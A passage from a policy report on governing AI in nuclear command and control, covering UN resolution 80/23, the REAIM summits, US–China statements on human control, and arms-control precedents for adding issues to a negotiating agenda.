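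Automation might also help a country make threats. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because nobody can easily call it off. So Singer's claim that militaries have no use for AI here is too strong. He is probably right about a first strike, and there is no public sign that any country is planning a fully automatic second strike.

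### Which risk a forum would discuss

If Singer is right, a forum that spent its time on a promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons would be asking governments to give up something they don't want. The promise would matter more for retaliation, where governments would be more tempted to use AI, but only if it covered systems that leaders switch on in advance. Nuclear-armed governments would have to agree on this, and they would be discussing their most secret equipment.

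The other risks in this dispute would suit different forums. Limits on hypersonic weapons are a matter for the countries that build them, and AI companies would have little to contribute. The fear of losing an AI race fits an AI summit much better, because the companies and many of the governments in that race attend. A summit could also take up the quality of models' advice in a crisis. The models in these experiments came from developers that already test their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and researchers could study them without access to nuclear secrets.

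## What have the UN disarmament bodies and military AI summits done?

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The Assembly demanded that people keep control over these systems, including any that use AI. A large majority voted for the resolution, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

Governments have used this record as a reason to leave the subject out of the AI summits. At Bletchley, for instance, Britain referred participants who raised military AI to REAIM. That was reasonable if the other forums could deal with it effectively.

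### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" on using military AI responsibly. It committed them to very little, which made it easy for rivals to join.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer Blueprint for Action. One clause called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Roughly 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain and France. China attended but did not endorse it.

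Like General Cotton's promise to the Senate, this clause covers early warning and the briefing a president receives, but it lets each government decide which actions are "critical". Even so, no AI summit has produced anything close to it.

Support then fell at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the closing document. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The American refusal is probably a greater setback than China's, because the United States had endorsed both earlier texts.

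Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, about two months before the AI summit in Geneva. By the time Swiss officials settle the Geneva text, they will know what governments were willing to sign in Nairobi.

### What resolution 80/23 asks of governments

Mexico led work on General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its diplomats began consultations in July 2025 and submitted a draft to the First Committee that October. The General Assembly's record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. All six countries belong to the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so the nuclear-armed states had some reason to see the draft as part of a campaign against their arsenals.

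Mexico tried to make the draft easy to accept. Its delegate stressed that the draft would cost the UN nothing and would not create a new body or process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate also said that Mexico still regarded the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only guarantee against them.

The resolution has four operative paragraphs, the part of a UN resolution in which governments say what they want done.

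1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems until nuclear weapons have been eliminated, whether or not the systems use AI.
2. It urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies that affirm this and explain how they will put it into practice. The policies should also state that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly invites these states to tell relevant forums about their measures, but only voluntarily and without harming national security.
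3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, meaning steps that help rivals trust each other.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

The Assembly's demand is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it applies to warning centres as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. The preamble also covers dangers that a promise about the launch decision would not address, including shorter response times, false outputs and automation bias.

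The second paragraph has some gaps. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for the P5, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the Assembly was not addressing them. The wording is also unclear about automatic retaliation. A leader who switches on a system like the Soviet Perimetr during a crisis could say that a person had made the decision and the machine only carried it out.

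The resolution's third paragraph is the most relevant to AI summits. The Assembly wants governments to develop common understandings in disarmament bodies, at meetings of treaty parties and in "other related multilateral and regional forums". It does not mention AI summits, but a host could fairly argue that they qualify. Even if they don't, the resolution gives no reason to confine the subject to the UN.

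The agenda item in the fourth paragraph lets governments propose a new text but does not oblige anyone to write one. It is not clear from public reporting whether the First Committee voted on a follow-up in October or November 2026.

### How the vote went

The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

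Divided votes are normal in this field. Of the 63 drafts the First Committee approved that autumn, only 14 passed without a vote. The vote on the AI resolution is better judged against the vote on the resolution in support of the TPNW, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions.

The two resolutions had almost the same number of supporters, but the AI resolution had far fewer opponents. Many governments that reject the ban treaty seem to have abstained on AI instead of voting against it. Japan and Pakistan both did so. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan's delegate called the subject important and praised Mexico's efforts, but wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI.

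Switzerland went further by voting for the resolution on AI, though it abstained on the TPNW resolution. Switzerland will host the next AI summit, so the host has already taken a public position on AI in NC3. The Swiss delegate welcomed the resolution for raising legitimate concerns, but said that the draft did not deal with what is special about human control of nuclear weapons, was vague about the follow-up, and could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

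The Swiss also abstained on a paragraph about technical failures, because they thought it confused the dangers of AI with those of computers in general. They have a point, since an intruder can break into a warning network that contains no AI, and the false alarm of 1983 came from a satellite system built long before modern machine learning. A Swiss draft for Geneva would probably be narrower and more technical than Mexico's.

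Egypt voted in favour but had the opposite complaint. It regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which rejected the text anyway. That criticism is fair for those states, but the compromise did win some support elsewhere. The Swiss delegate said the changes had contributed to Switzerland's vote in favour.

### Why the nuclear-armed states withheld their support

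The table shows how the nine states voted on resolution 80/23 and on 80/58, a broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted on the same day.

| State | 80/23, AI in NC3 | 80/58, military AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| France | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| China | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
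| India | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |

A commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists several of the reasons governments gave, including an objection by the United States, Britain and France that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. The objection is accurate, since the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that countries have given up their weapons, and does not mention better warning or more reliable communications.

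This was probably not the whole reason, however. Japan also wanted more balance but abstained, and Switzerland wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour. China abstained for reasons similar to the Western ones. Britain and France voted against a resolution that cites their own policy of keeping people involved in actions critical to nuclear decisions.

RSIS suggests that these governments did not want a non-binding text to create expectations about their behaviour, which seems the best explanation. A state can interpret or drop a policy it announced on its own, but if it accepts the Assembly's demand, 192 other governments can ask how it is complying.

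Russia's diplomats objected that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. The P5's risk-reduction dialogue did not cover AI as of early 2025, so this condition could delay a wider discussion for a long time. Russia could use the same argument against an AI summit, where even more of the participants would be outsiders.

Pakistan's criticism was more about substance. It argued that the resolution left out dangers beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose. Pakistan has good reason to worry about dangers beyond NC3, because a pledge of human control over India's nuclear command would not have given Pakistani officers any more time to identify the BrahMos missiles in May 2025.

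North Korea's position leaves little room for negotiation. Its delegate, speaking about other drafts, told the First Committee that no resolution should question the country's status as a nuclear power (United Nations transcript).

Outside experts disagree about how much the resolution is worth without these states. RSIS calls it a "first stepping stone" and values the continuing discussion it makes possible. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes it as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The editorial *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, welcomes the resolution but treats the opposition to it as a sign of grave danger.

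The votes alone don't show what governments plan to do with AI, because a government can oppose a resolution for unrelated reasons. The United States, for example, voted against the resolution while its military was promising to keep people in the loop. The vote does show that the states with nuclear weapons do not want other countries to supervise that promise.

### The wider resolution and the Geneva exchanges

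The Netherlands and South Korea, the countries behind REAIM, proposed Resolution 80/58 on military AI in general. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain and France were therefore willing to have the UN discuss military AI, as long as the text did not single out their nuclear command.

The United States supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against the 2025 one. It warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with central control over the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Michael Klare, who writes for the Arms Control Association's magazine, links the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. The American delegation also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty, according to Bjertén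 and Varella.

Holding the discussion at an AI summit instead of the UN might not overcome US resistance. In February 2026, two months after these votes, the United States declined to sign the non-UN REAIM document in A Coruña. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same month, possibly because that text contained no commitments on military AI.

Resolution 80/58 led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, where governments and campaign groups held what the UN called informal exchanges. It was the UN's first gathering on military AI as a whole. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend.

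Most of the discussion was about conventional war. Experts described systems that pick out targets, such as the Maven system that American forces had used in Iran, and others that recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for judgment and cause unintended escalation. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command, and many speakers insisted that people must make any decision on using nuclear weapons.

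Participants could not agree on what to do. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare describes the Russian representative as "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months thinking about next steps for the Assembly.

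The three days of informal talks in Geneva gave governments without nuclear weapons a chance to hear from technical experts, which many of them cannot easily do at home, though the talks were never likely to produce a rule. An AI summit could offer the same chance, with better access to the companies that build the models. But the nuclear part of the Geneva discussion suffered because the United States, which has published the most about its plans, was absent. A summit without the United States would be little better.

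### Treaty conferences and research

Mexico's resolution also encourages work at meetings of treaty parties. Parties to the NPT and the TPNW both held review conferences in 2026, and the two conferences illustrate opposite difficulties.

All of the P5 belong to the NPT, so its conferences bring them together with most of the world's other governments. But the parties adopt their final document by consensus, so one government can block the whole text over an unrelated dispute, as Russia did in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station. A sentence on AI could be lost this way even if every government accepted it. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

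The TPNW has the opposite membership. Its parties adopted a declaration on 4 December 2026 at a review conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons can easily agree on strict language about AI because none of them has an NC3 system to which it would apply. They can still put pressure on others, as the sponsors of resolution 80/23 do.

Research has attracted wider support than rules. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, has set up a new centre and forum on AI with funding from all the P5. This cooperation is modest, but the United States and Russia helped pay for it while opposing both of the Assembly's resolutions. Governments that refuse to negotiate over AI may still want to understand the risks and how their rivals see them.

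### What would count as human control

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity’s fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Klare, 2025). Hardly any government publicly disagrees, but Saltini found that it is hard to tell how far governments agree on what the statement means.

Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and calculates a 92% chance that an attack has begun. An officer has ninety seconds to review the result and cannot see how the system produced it. The officer passes it on, and a president decides whether to retaliate.

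The arrangement satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, because a person makes the final decision. The REAIM clause is harder to apply. The officer is certainly involved in informing the decision, but it is doubtful that someone who can only forward a number controls it. The Assembly demanded both control and oversight of the systems themselves, which suggests a stricter standard, but it defined neither term.

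SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, ran into this problem when it compared China, India and the United States. It looked for points at which the three might be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control", but official policy was not clear enough to tell, so its researchers also had to rely on technical journals, media coverage and industry reports. RSIS also expects the main challenge to be putting human control into practice. It asks what would count as oversight and how anyone could hold a government accountable for a system it keeps secret.

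A definition would have to answer practical questions, which might include how much time an officer should have to question a warning and whether a second source that uses no AI has to confirm it. Governments could discuss both points without revealing where their radars are or how their codes work. The Assembly has asked for such common understandings but has not supplied any.

Even with a good definition, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't check software that way, and a government could change the software the day after an inspection. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreigners examine its warning systems, since anyone who knew the systems' weaknesses could exploit them. Neither the REAIM clause nor the Assembly's resolution includes a way to check compliance.

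The Assembly asked governments to publish a policy and to explain in it how people will exercise control, not merely promise that they will. Outsiders can at least check whether a government has done both. This is a low standard, but it gives other governments something specific to ask about, and they could ask at an AI summit as easily as in the First Committee.

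## What have the nuclear-armed states agreed among themselves?

Russia told the General Assembly in 2025 that the nuclear-armed states should first discuss AI in their command systems among themselves. They have agreed on little so far. Britain, France and the United States promised human control in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed a narrower version in 2024. There is no sign that all five permanent members of the Security Council have made such a promise, let alone all nine nuclear-armed states. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

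### The 2022 working paper

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a short paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to that year's NPT review conference. In it, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise is the seventh of nine measures for reducing nuclear risk.

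The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies to old rule-based software as much as to a language model. The three governments also described the promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so none of them had to change anything. It is useful because the word "informing" extends it to warning and advice.

The three governments also said they would continue to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. This promise has attracted much less attention, but it may be the harder one to keep if AI speeds up a government's response.

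The three governments offered these measures for the whole conference to endorse. But in the same paper they condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia was unlikely to agree, and the conference ended without an agreed document anyway. Governments at the second REAIM summit adopted nearly the same wording in 2024, and General Cotton repeated its substance to the Senate in March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office.

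### The Biden–Xi statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government published its own account of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents affirmed that countries must "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that military AI called for prudence and careful thought about the risks.

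China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported, which makes it harder for China to disown. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two summaries and found that the American one largely repeated the previous year's, with the nuclear sentence as the notable addition.

The statement followed a year of contacts. Biden and Xi had agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That month an American official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western pledge. The United States and China also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN.

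Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to a transcript kept by the American Presidency Project. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) called it the first time China had said so at all, but that is less certain. Experts from the five countries had met online that June, and according to the organisers' summary, all five had already made such statements, individually or with allies. China had probably supported human control in general terms, without applying it so directly to nuclear use.

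The Lima sentence is narrower than the Western pledge because it covers only the decision, not the information that leads to it or the steps that carry it out. The two leaders did not define control, arrange a follow-up or say how either country would show it was complying. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had enough human control, although neither had told the other what that control consisted of.

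### Section 1638

Congress put part of the principle into American law a month later. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

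This section of the law covers the transmission of orders, which Biden and Xi left out. It does not clearly cover early warning or advice, since a president could act on a false AI warning while every officer followed the rule about positive action. It is also a statement of policy with no penalty. It is still harder to abandon than a readout, because only Congress can repeal it, while a president can stop mentioning a predecessor's statement.

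### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia's position is the least clear of the P5. The summary of the June 2024 meeting implies that Russia had supported human responsibility for nuclear decisions in some form, but it had no clear official policy on AI as of October 2025. It did join the rest of the P5 in a more general statement in January 2022, which affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

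India's nuclear doctrine, published in 2003, allows only civilian political leaders to authorise a retaliatory strike. It predates modern AI and does not address software that might inform the decision. Pakistan also reserves the decision for a national command authority, led by the prime minister. In the debate on the UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), Pakistan's diplomats were more concerned with dangers outside the command system.

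India and Pakistan are not in the P5, so their officials would not take part even if the P5 agreed to discuss AI. This is a serious gap, because the two neighbours have far less warning time than Russia and the United States.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

The Trump administration does not seem to have repeated the Lima sentence in public. It has, however, discussed AI with China at length.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. In his opening remarks, he called for the development of AI to be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He was talking about AI in general, not weapons. The two governments then set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

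The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two countries promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

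These channels could reduce nuclear risk even if nobody mentioned nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI agent run by criminals broke into a Chinese early-warning network. Chinese officials might suspect that the United States was preparing a first strike, and a quick message from the US government could help correct the mistake. But the Americans would first have to know about the break-in, and the Chinese officials would have to believe the message. It is also unclear whether the Americans would use the AI channel or the military one.

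The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

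This is the closest thing to a reaffirmation of the Lima statement. A nuclear strike would be a major military operation, so the agreement as Bessent described it rules out a launch by AI alone. It is also broader than the Lima statement because it includes conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than the Lima statement's "control". Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

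The table sets out the promises that include the United States.

| Promise | Made by | What people must do | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Control and take part in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Conference paper |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Readouts |
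| Section 1638, 2024 | US Congress | Take positive action to carry out a president's decision | Policy statement in law |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States, China | Be involved before any major military operation | Bessent's account in an interview |

The first row is the most demanding, and China has not accepted it. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, called for a joint pledge in September 2026. Trump and Xi could take up the idea in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

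American officials are more comfortable with such talks than with larger forums. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A government with this view may discuss human control with Beijing but refuse to discuss it at an AI summit, even one that produces only voluntary texts.

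### A declaration with Russia

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting on the same day. In their "Declaration toward Peace", the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes the rest of the declaration as UN reform, fuel supplies and a complaint about international courts, and suggests discarding it.

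China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the two larger powers, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, but in the declaration Xi accepted a dialogue with both. AI might be an easier subject for that dialogue than warheads, since a rule about human control would not limit the size of anyone's arsenal. Still, Reuters (2026) reported that Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

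### The P5 process

The P5 already have a place to discuss AI. Since 2010 their officials have met from time to time in the P5 process to explain their nuclear doctrines to each other. Deputy ministers or technical experts attend, but heads of state never have. The latest round took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The five countries did not announce the meeting, and the association learned of it from anonymous diplomats.

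None of the five governments has described what they discussed. France, which chairs the process, had set out its priorities in April: reducing strategic risks, halting the production of material for nuclear weapons, bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force, and starting talks on strategic stability. France did not mention AI, though officials could raise it under strategic risks or strategic stability.

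The atmosphere in New York was poor. That same week Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms control official, publicly accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests, in a presentation that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational". Such poor relations make it harder for a state to ask a rival how its warning software works.

### Why the P5 avoid the subject

The best public explanation for the governments' caution comes from unofficial talks. Since 2021 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in India, have brought together non-government experts from the five countries. In June 2024 the experts met online to discuss AI in NC3. The centre's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) lists the reasons for caution: confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was not yet mature enough, and even denial that there were any risks.

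Secrecy is the most reasonable of these, though governments could leave the technical details out of the talks. The experts also thought that secrecy was adding to tensions, because governments did not know what their rivals were doing, and that these tensions gave governments less reason to publish anything.

Competition is harder to overcome. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together. Bessent insisted that human involvement in military operations has nothing to do with competition. That is plausible for the final order to launch, which no leader seems eager to hand over to AI, but less so for early warning and intelligence, where each side hopes AI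 will give it an advantage.

The claim that the technology is immature is less convincing now, given how much AI has improved since June 2024. It was also a questionable reason to wait. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover systems that will keep changing for years.

Governments that have promised human control can hardly deny that there is something to discuss. Some may sincerely believe their own procedures are good enough, but they could still worry about a rival's, and they cannot learn about those without talking.

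The experts also struggled with how broad any talks should be. Many stressed that AI in NC3 could not be separated from cyberattacks and threats to satellites. Yet their summary concludes that a joint P5 declaration on human responsibility was achievable if governments kept it separate from other disputes. Both points are probably right, since a narrow declaration would be easier to obtain but would leave out some of the most likely ways AI could cause a crisis.

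### What private talks can do

Private talks can include governments that would refuse to sign a public text. Experts from Russia and China took part in the Geneva series while Russia was boycotting or opposing much of the public diplomacy on military AI. Participants can also test an idea without committing their countries to it, and drop it quietly if it fails.

The experts met again in Geneva in December 2024, and some of their conclusions went well beyond anything governments had accepted. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), they held that no military system should use neural networks, the technology behind language models and modern image recognition. The American military already relied on machine learning, so no large military power was likely to agree. They also made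 a much more modest proposal to add AI to the P5's existing glossary of nuclear terms, which could at least show whether the five mean the same thing by "human control".

It is hard to tell how much support any of these ideas had. The organisers wrote the summary, reported "several conflicting views" and warned that it was not a consensus document. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the talks. Non-government experts may not know what their own armed forces are building, and they cannot promise that a government will follow their advice.

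Official talks have more authority, but outsiders learn little from them. In October 2026, CNN reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed this. If the public can't establish who suggested a visit, it has little chance of finding out whether a government has kept a private promise about software.

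These small groups also leave out people who could contribute. The experts in June 2024 thought that every country had a stake in the subject and that AI specialists needed to understand its legal and political side. The P5 process brings together officials from five governments and has no regular place for AI companies. Perry World House thinks AI's commercial origins could be an advantage, because developers have already published some of their standards and testing methods. Governments could refer to those in an agreement without revealing anything about their classified systems.

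## What do earlier arms-control talks show about adding an issue to an agenda?

Experts from the P5 countries who met in June 2024 concluded that a joint declaration on AI was achievable if governments kept it separate from other disputes. A host who added nuclear risk to an AI summit's agenda would be doing the opposite. Scholars of negotiation call this issue linkage, which means joining separate subjects so that agreement on one depends on another. In past weapons talks, linkage has sometimes made a deal possible and sometimes wrecked one that was nearly finished.

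### How an added issue changes a bargain

Adding or removing issues can decide the outcome of a negotiation, as Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic*, though negotiators often treat the list as fixed. The choice of issues affects the zone of possible agreement, meaning all the deals that every party would prefer to no deal. If two governments care about different things, a second issue can create such a zone, because each can give way on the issue it cares less about. But the zone may shrink or disappear if one party would have to give up too much on the new issue. A powerful party can also use an added issue to gain while leaving the others worse off, for example by blocking something they badly need.

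Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding parties. In one example, a buyer is too cautious to pay a business owner's asking price alone, but can meet it after bringing in partners to share the risk. He also warned that extra issues take time, require more information and may affect each other in unforeseen ways.

There is some statistical evidence that linkage can work. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) examined European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers to include trade substantially raised the chance of agreement. But those governments were adding a benefit to a deal they were already considering. A nuclear clause would be a disadvantage for some of the governments at an AI summit, so this finding provides little evidence about whether they would accept one.

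### A worked example

Suppose three states are close to a deal on testing AI models. State A has nuclear weapons and leading AI companies. State B is A's ally. State C has neither nuclear weapons nor large AI companies, but it lies between two nuclear-armed rivals and wants a clause on nuclear risk. The numbers below are invented, and zero means no deal.

| State | Testing deal alone | Effect of nuclear clause | Deal with clause |
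|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | +7 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | +2 | 8 |

The clause raises the total from 6 to 8, so the three states together would be better off with it. But A would be worse off than with no deal, and under a consensus rule A can block the whole package.

C could try to win A's consent, perhaps by supporting A in another negotiation. How much C must offer depends on what A expects to happen if it refuses. If A expects the talks to collapse, anything worth more than 1 is enough, because it raises A's total payoff above zero. If A expects to get the testing deal alone, C must offer more than 4, because A would be giving up a deal worth 3 for one worth −1.

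On paper, C could give A something worth 4.5 points and B something worth 1.5, and still be left with 2, twice what it would get from the testing deal alone. All three would then prefer the package. But governments can't transfer points to each other, and a country like C may have little that a nuclear-armed state values that highly.

C might instead threaten to block the testing deal unless the clause goes in. C would lose only 1 if the talks failed, while A would lose 3, so the threat is fairly believable. But it wouldn't work, because A would let the talks fail rather than accept the clause without compensation.

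Suppose instead that a weaker clause reduces the deal's value to A by only 2, doesn't affect B and adds 3 for C. The package is worth 1 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C. The total is 7, less than with the full clause, but every state now prefers the package to no deal. A would still rather have the testing deal alone, but it would have a reason to accept the clause if C insisted on it.

The states could also put the clause in a separate document. That would protect the testing deal, but C would lose its leverage and, with these numbers, might be the only state to sign the clause.

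In real negotiations, nobody knows these numbers. A has reason to exaggerate how much the clause would harm it, and C has reason to hide how little it would lose if the talks failed.

### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to nuclear tests in 1958, when fallout from open-air tests was alarming people around the world. They wanted to ban all tests but could not agree about underground ones. Instruments at the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

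That summer the three governments left underground tests out of the ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could detect those tests from a distance, so inspections weren't needed. After five years of deadlock, their negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow in under two weeks.

Khrushchev had also tried to add an issue by asking NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to sign a non-aggression pact at the same time. The Western negotiators refused to make the test ban treaty depend on it and promised only to discuss it with their allies. Khrushchev accepted this, and the pact was never signed. He evidently valued the test ban enough to take it alone, as C would in the example if its threat failed.

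The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, which benefited people everywhere, including in countries that had no say in the talks. It also let the nuclear powers keep testing underground, which was what they wanted most. To win over his generals and the Senate, President John F. Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground testing. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. France and China, which did not sign, tested in the open air for years afterwards.

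Leaving out the hardest issue therefore produced a treaty quickly, but it removed much of the public pressure to deal with that issue. Governments did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest precedent for the format of the AI summits is a series of four meetings that President Barack Obama started in Washington in 2010. Leaders of 47 countries came to the first to discuss how to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. South Korea hosted the second in 2012, the Netherlands the third in 2014 and the United States the last in 2016. Like the AI summits, these meetings produced voluntary commitments and no treaty.

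Obama kept the agenda narrow. It left out arsenal reductions and barely covered material in military programmes, which made up more than four-fifths of the world's supply of material that could be used in a bomb. But the narrow agenda allowed India, Pakistan and Israel to attend, because none of them would have come to a meeting about giving up its weapons.

Participants agreed on a joint communiqué at each summit. Countries also brought individual pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", and group pledges, called "gift baskets". A government that disliked a gift basket could stay out of it without stopping the others. At The Hague in 2014, 35 of the 53 countries promised to build international security guidelines into their own rules. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join them at the time.

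More than a dozen countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium during the summit series. Ukraine shipped out the last of its stock in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. The summits also helped persuade enough governments to ratify a stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material, which entered into force in May 2016. Countries without nuclear weapons made many of these changes, while the nuclear-armed states gained protection against terrorism with little change to their own forces.

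The agenda did expand once without harm. At the Seoul summit, a year after the Fukushima reactor accident, participants added the connection between nuclear safety and nuclear security and paid more attention to radioactive sources of the kind found in hospitals. Nearly every government present already wanted to prevent accidents and thefts, so they gave up little by adding these subjects. In the worked example, this corresponds to adding mostly positive numbers.

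Obama kept nuclear arsenals off the agenda of the nuclear security summits partly to keep countries like Russia involved, but Russia still left for other reasons. In late 2014, after it had seized Crimea and Western countries had imposed sanctions, Russia announced that it would not help prepare the 2016 summit. It complained that the United States had too much influence over the series and argued that a selected group of countries should not give instructions to bodies with a wider membership, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. That summit, the last in the series, went ahead without Russia, which has more nuclear material than almost any other country.

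### The Conference on Disarmament

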